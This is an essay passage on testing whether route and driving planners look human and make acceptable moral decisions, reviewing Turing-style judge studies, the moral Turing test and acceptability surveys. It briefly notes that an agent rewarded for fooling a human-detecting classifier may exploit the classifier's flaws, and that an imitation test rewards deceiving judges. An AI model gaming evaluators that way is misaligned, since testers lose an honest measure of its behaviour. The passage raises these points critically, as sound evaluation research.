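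SOFAI came much closer to these routes than the fast solver did alone. This was expected, because the model that supplied the human-like routes was also SOFAI's slow solver. If the supervising module had called the slow solver for every move, the planner and the simulated people would have been the same program, and their routes would have differed only by chance. But after about 450 routes the module relied more on the fast solver than the slow one, so the experiment shows that the fast solver can learn from the slow one's routes without losing much quality. Whether a person would take any of those routes remains untested. The evidence that the model behaves like people on a grid comes from the comparison with 185 respondents on a single grid, so it shares that comparison's problems.

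The later version, *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), drops the comparison. It reports the length of SOFAI's routes, the time SOFAI needs, its penalties and the constraints it breaks, but no divergence from human or simulated routes. It still describes several behaviours as human-like, such as moving from slow to fast decisions with practice and taking more care when the risks are high. These are analogies with psychological findings about people, and the experiment had no human participants.

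The results on care also show why an average number of violations isn't enough. SOFAI broke an average of 0.94 constraints per route with its risk aversion at the maximum, down from 1.75 at the minimum. The standard deviation at the maximum was 2.17, more than twice the average, so some routes must have broken several constraints while many broke none. A tester would want to see the worst routes before calling the planner careful. Another successor, *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), applies the fast-and-slow design to language models to improve their performance on tasks.

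The recent studies that use recorded human routes involve robot hands, desktop software and games, and none of them includes moral rules. Collecting human routes for a task with moral rules would not be expensive. Nguyen and colleagues paid each participant at most $4.50 for 40 complete routes, which took between 15 and 30 minutes. Testers could add a school, a bus lane and a pavement to a similar grid and show participants these places instead of safety scores. With 100 participants, they could use half to choose the planner's weights and the other half for the comparison, including the baseline between people.

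## Testing whether judges can tell the planner from a person

A planner can match the couriers on every measure of route distance and still be recognisable as a machine because it stops abruptly at each kerb. People may also miss a difference that a formula detects. Testers who want to claim that a planner passes for a person therefore have to show its routes to judges and ask whether a person or a planner produced them.

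### Running a blind test

The procedure goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he proposed that a judge should question a person and a machine in writing and try to work out which was which. When the test is about routes, judges usually watch instead of asking questions. For the delivery robot, it could run like this:

1. The testers pair each of the planner's routes with a human route from the same scenario.
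2. They remove anything that reveals the source but has nothing to do with the decision, such as a courier's shadow.
3. They shuffle the pairs for each judge and toss a coin to decide which route goes on the left.
4. The judge chooses the route that a person seems more likely to have taken. "Don't know" is not an option, because cautious judges would use it more than bold ones.
5. The judge rates their confidence and writes down a reason.
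6. The testers keep the answers secret until the end, so that judges can't learn the planner's habits along the way.

Clues that reveal which recordings are human need to be removed carefully. For *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recorded people playing a video game. The players had to stop each recording by hand, so they stood still at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of these clips because judges could otherwise have identified the humans by the pause.

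Testers also have to choose between video and a drawing of the route on a map. Video shows how smoothly the robot turns and how long it hesitates, while a drawing shows little more than where it went. If testers want to know whether the robot's moral choices look human, drawings may be better, because judges watching a video can recognize the robot by a jerky turn even when its choices match a human courier's. But a drawing also leaves out a pause to let a child cross, unless testers mark it.

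### What a 50% success rate shows

Judges who guess will be right about half the time, so a planner that passes for a person should produce a success rate near 50%. A rate of 20% would mean that judges can see a difference but are misreading it. An overall rate of 50% can also hide clear differences between the planner's routes and the human ones, for example if judges pick the human route in 90% of the playground pairs but only 10% of the ambulance-bay pairs.

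Small tests are a bigger problem. If judges get exactly half of their answers right, these are the 95% confidence intervals for their true success rate:

| Number of judgments | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

Suppose judges can pick out the planner 65% of the time. In a test with 20 judgments, they need 15 right answers before the result differs significantly from guessing, and they will reach that in only about one test in four. In the rest, the testers may report that judges couldn't tell the difference. The intervals also assume that the judgments are independent. Four hundred judgments of the same five pairs provide much less information than 400 judgments of different pairs.

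Even a perfect judge will do badly if each pair contains too little information. Let p be the proportion of couriers who take the safe road at a junction and q the proportion of the planner's runs that do. A judge who knows both proportions and sees one route from each source can achieve a success rate of at most

½ + ½ · |p − q|

If 80% of couriers take the safe road and the planner always does, a judge comparing one courier route with one of the planner's can be right at most 60% of the time, because the two routes are the same in four pairs out of five and the judge has to guess. If the judge instead compares ten courier routes with ten of the planner's, at least one courier will have taken the fast road 89% of the time, which raises the limit to about 95%. People who live on the robot's street will see far more than ten trips, so they may easily recognise a planner that passed a test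 with single routes.

### Running to a target in a video game

In the game that Devlin and colleagues used, a character starts on an island, jumps across to the main map and runs to one of 16 possible targets. The game has no moral content. Two AI agents had learned by trial and error to reach the target quickly. The "symbolic" agent received only numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

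Sixty judges, recruited through the researchers' internal company mailing lists, watched ten pairs of videos each. Half compared human players with the hybrid agent and picked the human 84% of the time. The other half compared human players with the symbolic agent and picked the human 77% of the time. Both groups also compared the two agents with each other and, on average, found the hybrid more human-like, even though it was slightly easier to tell from real people. The groups saw different clips, which may explain this result, but an improvement on the previous version of a planner may not bring it closer to passing.

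Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, looked at what might have shown judges that these agents were not human. The agents swung the camera wildly, often ran into walls and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The researchers trained a new agent with a penalty for each of these faults and gave it a finer choice of turning angles. They then showed each judge, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, six pairs of videos, with a human player in one video and an agent in the other.

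| Agent | Judges | Median success rate | Middle half of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67% to 100% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 67% to 100% |
| New agent | 92 | 50% | 33% to 67% |

If every judge had guessed at random on all six pairs, the middle half of judges would have got between two and four right, or 33% to 67%. The new agent's result is therefore what guessing would produce.

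The researchers' rule for passing is less convincing. An agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median success rate includes 50%. Having fewer judges widens the interval, which makes it easier to pass. Milani and colleagues had enough judges to avoid this problem, and the new agent also passed when they repeatedly drew random samples of 50. But the median can also be 50% when some judges always spot the machine. Suppose 65 out of 100 judges get three of six pairs right and the other 35 get all six right. The median and both ends of its interval are 50%, although the judges as a whole are right 67.5% of the time.

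All the judges of a given agent also saw the same six pairs, so the result for the new agent is good evidence of how people respond to those six runs but weaker evidence of how they would respond to others.

### The cues that judges used

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the judges' written reasons by the features they mentioned. The most common features were smooth movement, attention to the surroundings and a sense of purpose. Judges usually took these as signs of a human, and their absence as a sign of a machine.

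Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smooth movement equally often, but the accurate ones more often cited it as evidence that a player was human. The inaccurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to move perfectly. One judge who chose wrongly explained that "a human generally would take the easiest route". Whether a planner passes such a test therefore depends partly on what judges believe about machines, and those beliefs will change as people see more robots.

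Judges were as confident in their answers about the new agent as in those about the symbolic one, although they were right much less often about the new agent. Their experience with video games made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The judges' reasons also showed that the question was ambiguous. The researchers had asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". In a sample of 53 answers, only two clearly referred to how people move in real life. Eleven referred to how a player controls a character, and the other 40 were unclear. Bumping into a wall looks unnatural for a runner but normal for someone holding a game controller. Testers of a delivery robot face the same ambiguity, since "human" could mean that the robot moves like a courier on foot or that somebody is steering it remotely. *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* describes a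 test of the second kind, in which people tried to tell when a human was controlling a Sony robot dog.

### Replacing judges with a classifier

Testers can't recruit 60 judges every time a designer changes a weight, so Devlin and colleagues trained six programs to tell human players from agents. They used clips labeled with their true source rather than with the judges' answers, and tested the programs on clips of players who had not appeared in the training data.

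The two best programs classified 85% of the test clips correctly, about as well as the judges had done with pairs. Both programs used only the character's position at each moment, not the video. The worst program used a drawing of the route from above, which contained no timing, and classified 58% correctly.

No program could reliably predict which of the two agents judges would find more human-like, and some ranked the agents in the opposite order from the judges. This makes such a program less useful, because a designer who already knows that the planner looks like a machine mostly wants to know whether the latest version looks more human. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding an agent directly for being classified as human by the program, since the agent may learn to exploit the program's weaknesses instead of moving more like a person.

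### Cutting in front of another car

Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, tested driving instead of running. In their simulator, either a human driver or one of three driver models controlled a car that cut into another car's lane. The pre-optimised model had calculated the best action for each situation in advance, using a statistical model of recorded traffic. The game-theory model weighed safety against the space available. The rule-based model kept a constant speed and cut in only when a collision was far enough off.

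The researchers recorded each driver from four starting positions, which gave 16 clips. They showed these one at a time to 92 judges and asked whether the driver was human.

| Driver | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Human | 69% |
| Pre-optimised model | 74% |
| Game-theory model | 63% |
| Rule-based model | 35% |

When judges see one clip at a time, testers should compare each model with the real human driver rather than with 50%, because judges may generally tend to answer "human". These judges took the human driver for a machine 31% of the time and the pre-optimised model for one 26% of the time. In a set with equal numbers of human and pre-optimised clips, they would have been right (69% + 26%) / 2 = 47.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. For the rule-based model the figure is 67%.

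Woo and Ahn conclude that judges couldn't distinguish the pre-optimised and game-theory models from the human, because neither model's rate differed from the human's by a statistically significant amount. The evidence is weaker for the game-theory model. If we treat the 368 judgments of each driver as independent, that model's true rate could be anything from about 13 percentage points below the human's to 1 point above.

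The researchers also began a study in which judges drove the other car themselves. The judges took the human driver to be human 75% of the time, the pre-optimised and game-theory models 62.5% of the time, and the rule-based model 12.5% of the time. These are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight judges. But judges who take part may well find it easier to feel the difference between a person and a machine, and driving the other car is closer to how people will encounter self-driving cars.

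These judges found a cut-in less human when the car steered sharply at the start or slowed down while crossing the lane marking. Woo and Ahn then changed the pre-optimised model's cost function so that the car steered more gradually and braked later. Such changes can make a car look more human without making its decision to cut in more considerate. The rule-based model, which looked least human, followed the kind of conservative rules that carmakers use in driver-assistance systems. Woo and Ahn did not ask the judges which of the four drivers they would prefer to have in front of them.

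### Choosing generated behaviour over human behaviour

An experiment by Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) shows how easily people can read too much into a good score for human-likeness. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* describes GEMS, a program that simulates people doing everyday tasks at home. One part of it uses a language model to propose actions that serve the current goal. Another retrieves habits that fit the situation, such as touching one's nose when thinking hard, and a third chooses which action to take. In one run, a simulated man who was supposed to clean the house first sat down on the sofa, then started organising the bookshelf and stopped to read a book.

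The researchers compared GEMS with four other programs and with records of real people. Fifty-three judges read sequences of actions, and another 41 watched animated videos. Each judge saw one pair of behaviours for every combination of two sources and chose the one that seemed more human-like.

Judges chose GEMS over the human example in 43.4% of the written comparisons (23 of 53) and 46.3% of the video comparisons (19 of 41), with each judge making the comparison once. The 95% confidence intervals are about 31% to 57% and 32% to 61%, so the results are compatible with judges being unable to tell the difference, but also with judges choosing the real person more than two-thirds of the time. Bao and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. They reasonably conclude that GEMS can produce believable behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that this behaviour is indistinguishable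 from a person's.

The judges answered a question about resemblance, so the figures also don't mean that nearly half of them approved of what GEMS did or would rather have it in their house. The human examples came from two existing datasets, so the people in them had not received the same tasks as GEMS.

The experiment gives better evidence that habits make behaviour look human. Judges preferred the full program to a version without habits in 66.0% of the written comparisons and 68.3% of the video comparisons, and both differences were statistically significant. This matters for an ethical planner because a habit can make its behaviour look more human while making its decisions worse. For example, a robot carrying insulin would probably look more human if it stopped to look in a bookshop window, but the delay would leave the patient worse off.

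### The moral Turing test

The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Turing's test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In their test, a judge talks only about moral questions with a hidden person and a hidden machine. The machine passes as a moral agent if judges can't identify it more often than chance. The test is attractive because testers don't have to settle first which moral theory is correct.

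Allen, Varner and Zinser saw two problems with this. A conversation tests how well a machine talks about morality, which may have little to do with how it acts. And a machine might fail the test because judges can identify it by its better behavior.

They therefore suggested a comparative moral Turing test. Judges read pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with anything that would identify the source removed. The judges say which of the two acted less morally, instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if judges don't choose it significantly more often than the person.

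This version suits planners well, because it deals with actions and doesn't penalise a machine for being better than people. But it can still pass a planner whose decisions are unacceptable. Take the planner that cuts across the ambulance bay on 80% of its runs, as the couriers do. If testers pair the runs at random, the pairs will look like this:

| What happens in the pair | Share of pairs | Judged less moral |
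|---|---|---|
| Both cross the bay | 64% | Either, by guessing |
| Only the planner crosses | 16% | Planner |
| Only the courier crosses | 16% | Courier |
| Neither crosses | 4% | Either, by guessing |

Judges will choose the planner half the time, so it passes both this test and the original one, even though most judges think that nobody should cross the bay.

Allen, Varner and Zinser recognised that a comparison with people may set the standard too low. One remedy they considered was to require that judges never find the machine worse than the person in any pair. The hospital planner would fail that test because in 16% of pairs it crosses the bay and the courier doesn't. But if every courier crossed the bay, the planner could cross it every time and still pass.

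### Objections to a test of imitation

Critics of the moral Turing test object to the very idea of judging machines by how well they imitate people. A machine that has to pass for a person gains by deceiving the judges, and mannerisms like those in GEMS could help it do so. It can also give the right answers for bad reasons or for no reason.

Imitating people can also keep a machine from doing things that people can't do. Suppose the delivery robot is most of the way up a long ramp when someone in a wheelchair starts down. A courier would squeeze against the rail, but the robot reverses 40 metres in a straight line at a steady speed and waits at the bottom. Hardly anyone walks backwards that far, so nearly every judge would recognise the machine, but probably none would object to what it did. To pass the test, the robot would have to squeeze past as a courier would.

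The critics propose verification instead, in which designers make the machine's reasoning open to inspection and show that it reliably predicts what the machine will do. Planners suit this method because their rules and costs are usually written down. But verification can't reveal a mistake in the specification, such as the faulty definition of "means to an end" that Lindner and colleagues found, so testers should use both methods.

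Others argue that a computer only processes symbols without understanding them, so no performance could show that it acts morally. A common reply is that people also judge one another's morality by what they say and do, since they can't read each other's minds. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn argues that passing the test is enough to show that an AI can act morally. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024 with an article contrasting the moral test with Turing's own, and Bohn replied in 2025.

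People testing a planner can set most of this dispute aside, because a hospital can decide whether a robot may cross the ambulance bay without knowing whether it is a moral agent. But they need to be careful about designing a planner to pass the test. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes using principles from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to study human moral thinking and then build systems that can pass. Its example is an agent on a grid that learns to balance profit against fair dealing. If such an agent learned from traders who overcharge one customer in ten, it might do the same, and this would help it pass.

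### Moral answers from language models

In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate the quality of written moral evaluations. People had written some of the evaluations, and GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, had written the others. Participants didn't know at first that any came from a computer, and they rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human ones on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told participants that a computer had written some of the evaluations and asked them to identify which ones. Participants did so significantly more often than chance.

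GPT-4's results were therefore consistent with passing the comparative test, but it failed the identification test. The researchers suggest, while allowing for other explanations, that people may have recognized its answers because they seemed better than the human ones. A tester who ran only the identification test would have recorded a failure and missed that people thought more highly of the machine's answers.

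In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues later compared AI with a higher human standard. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

In both experiments people judged written text, but a model that writes well about moral problems may still plan badly. Fluent prose can also raise an answer's ratings even when its conclusion is no better. Testers can avoid this effect by showing judges what the planner did, without its explanations, and describing the human routes in the same style.

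## Asking judges whether a decision is acceptable

A planner can pass for a human courier by cutting corners as couriers do, so testers also need to ask judges whether its decisions are acceptable. Judges will readily answer, but small changes in wording can make the question about something other than acceptability.

### Wording the question

Suppose the delivery robot is taking insulin to a patient when it finds a fallen branch across the pavement. It drives round the branch on an empty cycle lane, which local rules forbid robots to use. Going back to a crossing and using the opposite pavement would have taken two minutes longer.

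| What the tester wants to know | Question for the judge | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Was it acceptable for the robot to use the cycle lane in this situation? | Yes, the lane was empty |
| Best | Which of the routes open to the robot was the best? | The opposite pavement |
| Usual | What would most couriers have done here? | Stepped over the branch |
| Legal | Do the rules allow a delivery robot in this cycle lane? | No |
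| Blameless | Does anyone deserve blame for the robot being in the cycle lane? | The council, for leaving the branch there |
| Trusted | Would you let this robot deliver your own medicine? | Not until I know more about it |

One person could give all six answers without contradiction. A tester who asked only about the rules, or only about the best route, would record a failure. Acceptability is a lower standard than "best", since several routes can be acceptable in the same situation. There can also be situations where no route is acceptable.

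Judges can also find a decision unacceptable without blaming the person who made it. If a courier walks through the ambulance bay because a storm has blown down the sign, most judges may think that nobody should walk there, yet few would blame him. When a planner chooses the route, judges may blame the designer, the hospital or nobody, and those who blame nobody may still disapprove of the route. Trust also depends on other things, such as the robot's record and how the judge feels about robots in general.

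Words such as "right", "appropriate" and "reasonable" could refer to several rows of the table, so testers should avoid them. Judges also need to know whether the question is about one action or the whole route. The robot that leaves the garden gate open, for example, does nothing objectionable at any single step. Testers can ask about the whole route first, then ask judges who reject it to mark where it became unacceptable.

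### Choosing the form of the answer

A yes-or-no question suits acceptability best, because a judge either permits the decision or doesn't. The result is also easy to understand, for example "82 out of 100 judges accepted the route". But a judge who struggled for a minute to decide gives the same "yes" as one who saw no problem.

A scale from 1 to 10 records how acceptable a judge finds a decision, and it can detect a small effect with fewer judges than a yes-or-no question. But testers can't tell which scores mean "acceptable", since one judge may give a 5 to a decision they would barely accept and another to a decision they would reject. Testers who use a scale should therefore ask the yes-or-no question as well.

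Paired choices work well for comparing two versions of a planner, because people find it easier to say which of two routes is worse than to rate each one. But like the comparative moral Turing test, they can't show that either route is acceptable.

Written reasons take a long time to read, but they can reveal that a judge misunderstood the scenario or knows something the designer didn't. A practical compromise is to ask every judge for a yes or no and a strength rating, but ask for reasons only from those who say no and a sample of those who say yes. Judges should give their verdict before their reasons, in case writing the reasons changes their opinion of the decision.

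### When people accept queue-jumping

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) asked people yes-or-no questions about the rule against pushing into a queue, which almost everyone knows. They want AI systems to recognise when a constraint should be overridden. One of their examples is a park's ban on vehicles, which hardly anyone would apply to an ambulance, although the wording covers it.

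In 2020 the researchers recruited 407 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in one of three queues, either at a deli (12 scenarios), outside a single-person bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In each scenario someone wanted to skip the queue for a different reason, and participants said whether this was OK.

The scenarios differed in how long the person would delay the queue, how much the person would gain, whether the people waiting would gain too, and how likely the situation was. The researchers also noted whether the person had already queued once and whether they wanted the main service, such as buying something at the deli.

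Participants also rated, on a scale from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off pushing in would leave the first, middle and last people in the queue, the queue as a whole, and the person pushing in. They rated what would happen if everyone in that situation pushed in, which the researchers call universalization. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the situation was to occur on any given day.

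The paper's appendix gives average answers for each scenario, which make sense only as the share of people who said no. On that reading, these are some of the shares who said yes:

| Queue | Who wants to go first | Said it was OK |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | A diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | Someone who dropped a soup spoon and needs another | 85% |
| Deli | Someone very hungry after a 24-hour fast for a colonoscopy | 31% |
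| Deli | Someone with questions about next week's catering order | 31% |
| Deli | Someone who wants a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | Someone about to throw up | 86% |
| Bathroom | Someone who may have left a jacket inside | 80% |
| Bathroom | Someone who only needs to wash their hands | 46% |
| Airport | Someone whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | Someone who left a jacket at the check-in counter | 50% |
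| Airport | Someone whose flight leaves in 3 hours | 19% |

These proportions fit a total of 400 people, not 301, so they may include participants who failed the attention check.

No simple rule produces this pattern. If people only applied "no pushing in", every figure would be close to zero. "You may push in unless you want the main service" doesn't fit either, because the diabetic wants the main service and the catering customer doesn't. The reason for pushing in matters a great deal, since three customers who all want food get approval from 89%, 31% and 21% of people. The place seems to matter as well, because 80% would let someone fetch a jacket from the bathroom but only 50% would let someone back into the airport queue after fetching one.

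Awad and colleagues found that verdicts at the airport differed significantly from those at the deli and the bathroom. But they compared four reasons from each place, and the reasons weren't the same, which may explain some of the difference.

People who expected more harm to others were less likely to accept the act, and the answer to "what if everyone did it?" had the strongest correlation with the verdict. People's estimates of how much the person pushing in would gain made no clear difference. This is compatible with the diabetic's 89% because the test compared people judging the same scenario. It suggests that those who thought the diabetic would gain a lot were no more lenient than those who thought she would gain a little.

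The same problem arises when a delivery robot queues for a hospital lift. A hard constraint against going ahead of anyone treats a robot carrying insulin the same as one carrying shoes, and so does a fixed penalty. Before testers write or assess such a constraint, they should ask judges whether the same act is acceptable for several different reasons and in several places.

### Predicting the verdicts

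Awad and colleagues then built a model to predict each participant's answers. They started from CP-nets, which are diagrams of preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat. Their extension, the SEP-net, has three layers: the scenario, a person's estimates of the effects, and the verdict. The better of their two versions works like this:

1. For each scenario and each kind of estimate, the program sorts the answers it learns from into four groups, from lowest to highest.
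2. It notes which verdict was more common in each group.
3. For a new answer, it finds the group that each of the person's estimates falls into and counts that group's verdict as a vote. It ignores the estimate of what the person pushing in would gain.
4. It predicts the verdict with the most votes, and breaks ties in favour of the more common verdict for that place.

The program correctly predicted 78.7% of verdicts in data it had not learned from. XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, scored the same, and a random forest, another common method, scored 76.5%. The two weakest competitors scored between 71% and 72%. The original paper's claim that the SEP-net outperforms its competitors is therefore too strong. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a short summary of the work, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) say that it matches XGBoost in accuracy and trains much faster.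 The SEP-net is also easier to inspect, because a designer can look up every vote.

The researchers didn't report how well a much simpler program would do, but the figures in the appendix imply that always giving the majority verdict for each scenario would be right about 72% of the time. The model is given each person's own estimates of the effects and still gets about one verdict in five wrong, so those estimates add only about 7 percentage points. A robot at the hospital lift won't have them for the people in the queue.

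The study covers single acts under one rule. Awad and colleagues hope to turn such data into preferences that a planner can use to find acceptable ways to break a rule.

### Character, rules and outcomes on the road

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) used a 10-point scale to test the Agent-Deed-Consequence model in everyday driving. In this model, a moral judgment depends on a person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and how things turn out.

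They recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy through a mailing list and North American university departments. Of the 306 who finished, they excluded 32 who had given the same answer throughout a set of questions, which left 274.

Each participant read one version of each of two short stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is late driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or accelerates, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other story, a man described as compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the animal hospital. He obeys or ignores the traffic rules, with or without an accident. Each story had eight versions, one for every combination.

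Participants then rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), once for themselves and once for society. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them. Testers should still collect them separately, because a rating "for society" is partly a guess about what other people think.

Following the rule raised the average rating by 2.73 points, a good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.08. In the school story, character and conduct combined like this:

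| | Accelerates | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Judges were asked about what the driver did, but they rated the same stop at the same light three points higher when the parent was caring. Anyone comparing a planner with people should therefore describe both in the same neutral words. If the human route belongs to "Tom, a conscientious courier" and the other to "Unit 7", the ratings will reflect those descriptions as well as the routes.

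The evidence for the model comes almost entirely from the school story. The model's three factors and participants' moral preferences together explained about 49% of the variation in ratings for that story, but only about 8% for the cat story, where the result was not significant. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that the cat story may not have conveyed the factors well, and they left it out of their later tests. They may be right, but they wrote two stories to show that the model holds in different situations, and the results supported it in only one of them.

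They also used a questionnaire to sort the philosophers into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists, and found no significant difference in how much weight these groups gave each factor. In NC State's press release *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, co-author Veljko Dubljević says the groups "all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings therefore generalise.

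That claim goes well beyond the data. With 37 deontologists and eight versions of each story, only four or five of them read each version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The labels are also doubtful. The "virtue ethicists" may just be people who agree with most statements, since they agreed with deontological statements more than the deontologists did (5.47 against 5.15 on a 7-point scale) and with utilitarian statements more than the utilitarians did (5.93 against 5.53).

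### Text or video

A follow-up study by the same group, *Goodness behind a wheel*, used slightly adapted versions of both stories with 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories and the others watched computer-generated clips. These are the average ratings:

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver followed the rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver broke the rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
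| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

People who watched the clips preferred drivers who followed the rule, but those who read the text preferred drivers who broke it. The 2025 study found the opposite preference among readers of nearly the same text. The researchers suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation, or paid more attention to other parts of the story, but the experiment can't show which. The driver's character had the most consistent effect, making a difference of 3.72 points in the clips and 1.06 in the text.

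These results show the risk of testing a planner with a single set of written stories. Testers should show the planner's routes and the human routes in the same format, then repeat part of the test in another format. If the verdict on breaking a rule differs between the formats, they shouldn't report either verdict as what people think.

### Whether judges should see the outcome

Readers in the follow-up study rated driving about two points lower when it ended in a collision. But a planner has to choose before the outcome occurs. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that their stories have this problem, which philosophers call moral luck. When two drivers take the same risk, people judge the unlucky one more harshly.

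Suppose the delivery robot crosses the playground because the chance of meeting children is one in ten. On one run, a child bumps into it and grazes a knee. The decision was the same as on the quiet runs, but if judges compare that run with a courier's quiet trip, the planner will look worse because of bad luck.

For judges to assess the decision, testers should stop the description or video at the moment of choice and tell them what the planner knew, including the probabilities. The insulin planner's hypothetical retrospection follows a similar principle.

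If judges see the planner's probabilities but not the outcome, they won't mark a decision down for bad luck, but they can also miss that the planner was badly informed. Suppose the planner puts the chance of meeting children at one in ten when it is really four in ten. Judges who see only the planner's figure may approve of a decision based on a mistake. Testers should check the probabilities separately and tell judges what a careful planner could have known.

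A test of how the public will react after an accident should include the outcome, because the public will know what happened. Testers can show the outcome to one group of judges and withhold it from another, since people can't easily disregard an injury they have just seen. The difference between the two groups' verdicts then measures how much the outcome affects them.

### Scoring trajectories against assumed reasons

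Collecting verdicts is slow, and a car may compare hundreds of trajectories in a second. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose calculating how well each trajectory serves the people it affects. They apply the method to a car behind a cyclist, a situation much like one that some of them discussed with 18 specialists.

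In this version, the cyclist is riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit. Nothing is coming the other way, but double solid lines forbid overtaking. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. The method considers three parties, each with one reason:

- The policymaker wants the car to obey the lane markings. This score falls as the car moves further over the line.
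- The driver wants to save time. This score falls once the car has followed the cyclist for too long.
- The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. This score falls when the car comes too close, and also when it follows for too long.

Each score lies between 0 and 1 at every moment, and the program averages it over the trajectory T. The total is then:

S(T) = B · (w_P·S_P + w_D·S_D + w_C·S_C)

where the weights w add up to 1 and B is a balance factor. B is 1 when the three weights are equal, decreases as they become more unequal, and reaches 0 if any party has no weight.

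With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Overtaking with the large gap scored highest when the cyclist was given more weight, and staying behind scored highest when the policymaker was given enough weight. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone, but it does little to correct lopsided weights. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number. A designer who gives the driver 90% of the weight will get low scores, but the car will still choose the trajectory it would have chosen without the factor.

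The scores also contain implicit moral judgments. All of them decline at the same rate, 0.2. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, being one metre over the line, one metre too close to the cyclist or one second too long behind her each reduces the relevant score by 18%. Suryana and colleagues cite evidence that drivers grow impatient and that cyclists dislike having a car behind them, which supports the direction of these effects but not their relative sizes. They didn't ask any policymakers, drivers or cyclists to judge the four trajectories.

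The researchers write that the method reveals tensions and does not endorse breaking the law, and that a police officer may treat any crossing of a solid line as a violation. They also call for studies of how people interpret the car's actions.

A tester could show the four trajectories to cyclists, drivers and traffic officers and ask each group which ones are acceptable. If 70% of cyclists reject the small gap, the formula for the cyclist needs work, whatever weights the designers chose. People might also reject all four, which the score can't detect because it only ranks the options. In the simulation, the system looks for alternatives once the score falls below 0.7, but no human verdicts link that threshold to what people would accept.

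### Checking a simulated judge against people

In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked a simulated judge against people, though they studied AI agents that plan trips from a user's request rather than moral decisions. Someone who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might happily accept a lower rating if the meals cost less than half as much, but won't think to mention it before seeing the options. A planner that treats the 3.8 minimum as fixed will never find those restaurants.

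The researchers built a simulated user to test thousands of revised requests. It scores every plan with a hidden formula. It accepts a plan if the plan meets one non-negotiable condition and scores no more than 0.05 below the best plan that fits the original request. A language model without access to the formula puts these decisions into words.

Twenty people then judged six trips each on behalf of a described traveller. They chose between a plan that fitted the request and one that broke a condition but offered something in return. The traveller valued what was offered in the real trade-offs but didn't care about what was offered in the decoys. Each trip had a real and a decoy version, which made 12 scenarios.

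In each of the six real trade-offs, most participants chose the plan outside the request, but they mostly kept to the request for the decoys. The majority choice matched the simulated user's in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and participants split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time (95% confidence interval 66% to 85%).

Zhang and colleagues point out that no fixed set of answers could have scored higher than 76%, because the participants disagreed with one another. If seven out of ten people choose one plan, a simulated judge that gives a single answer can match at most 70% of them. As with route distances, the fair baseline is how much people differ from one another.

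The decoys are the part most worth copying. A simulated judge of delivery routes might approve of a robot crossing the playground with insulin because the patient needs it, or because the judge approves whenever the description includes a reason. Testers can find out which by adding a decoy in which the robot crosses to reach its favourite charging point. If the simulated judge accepts that and people don't, it isn't responding to reasons as people do.

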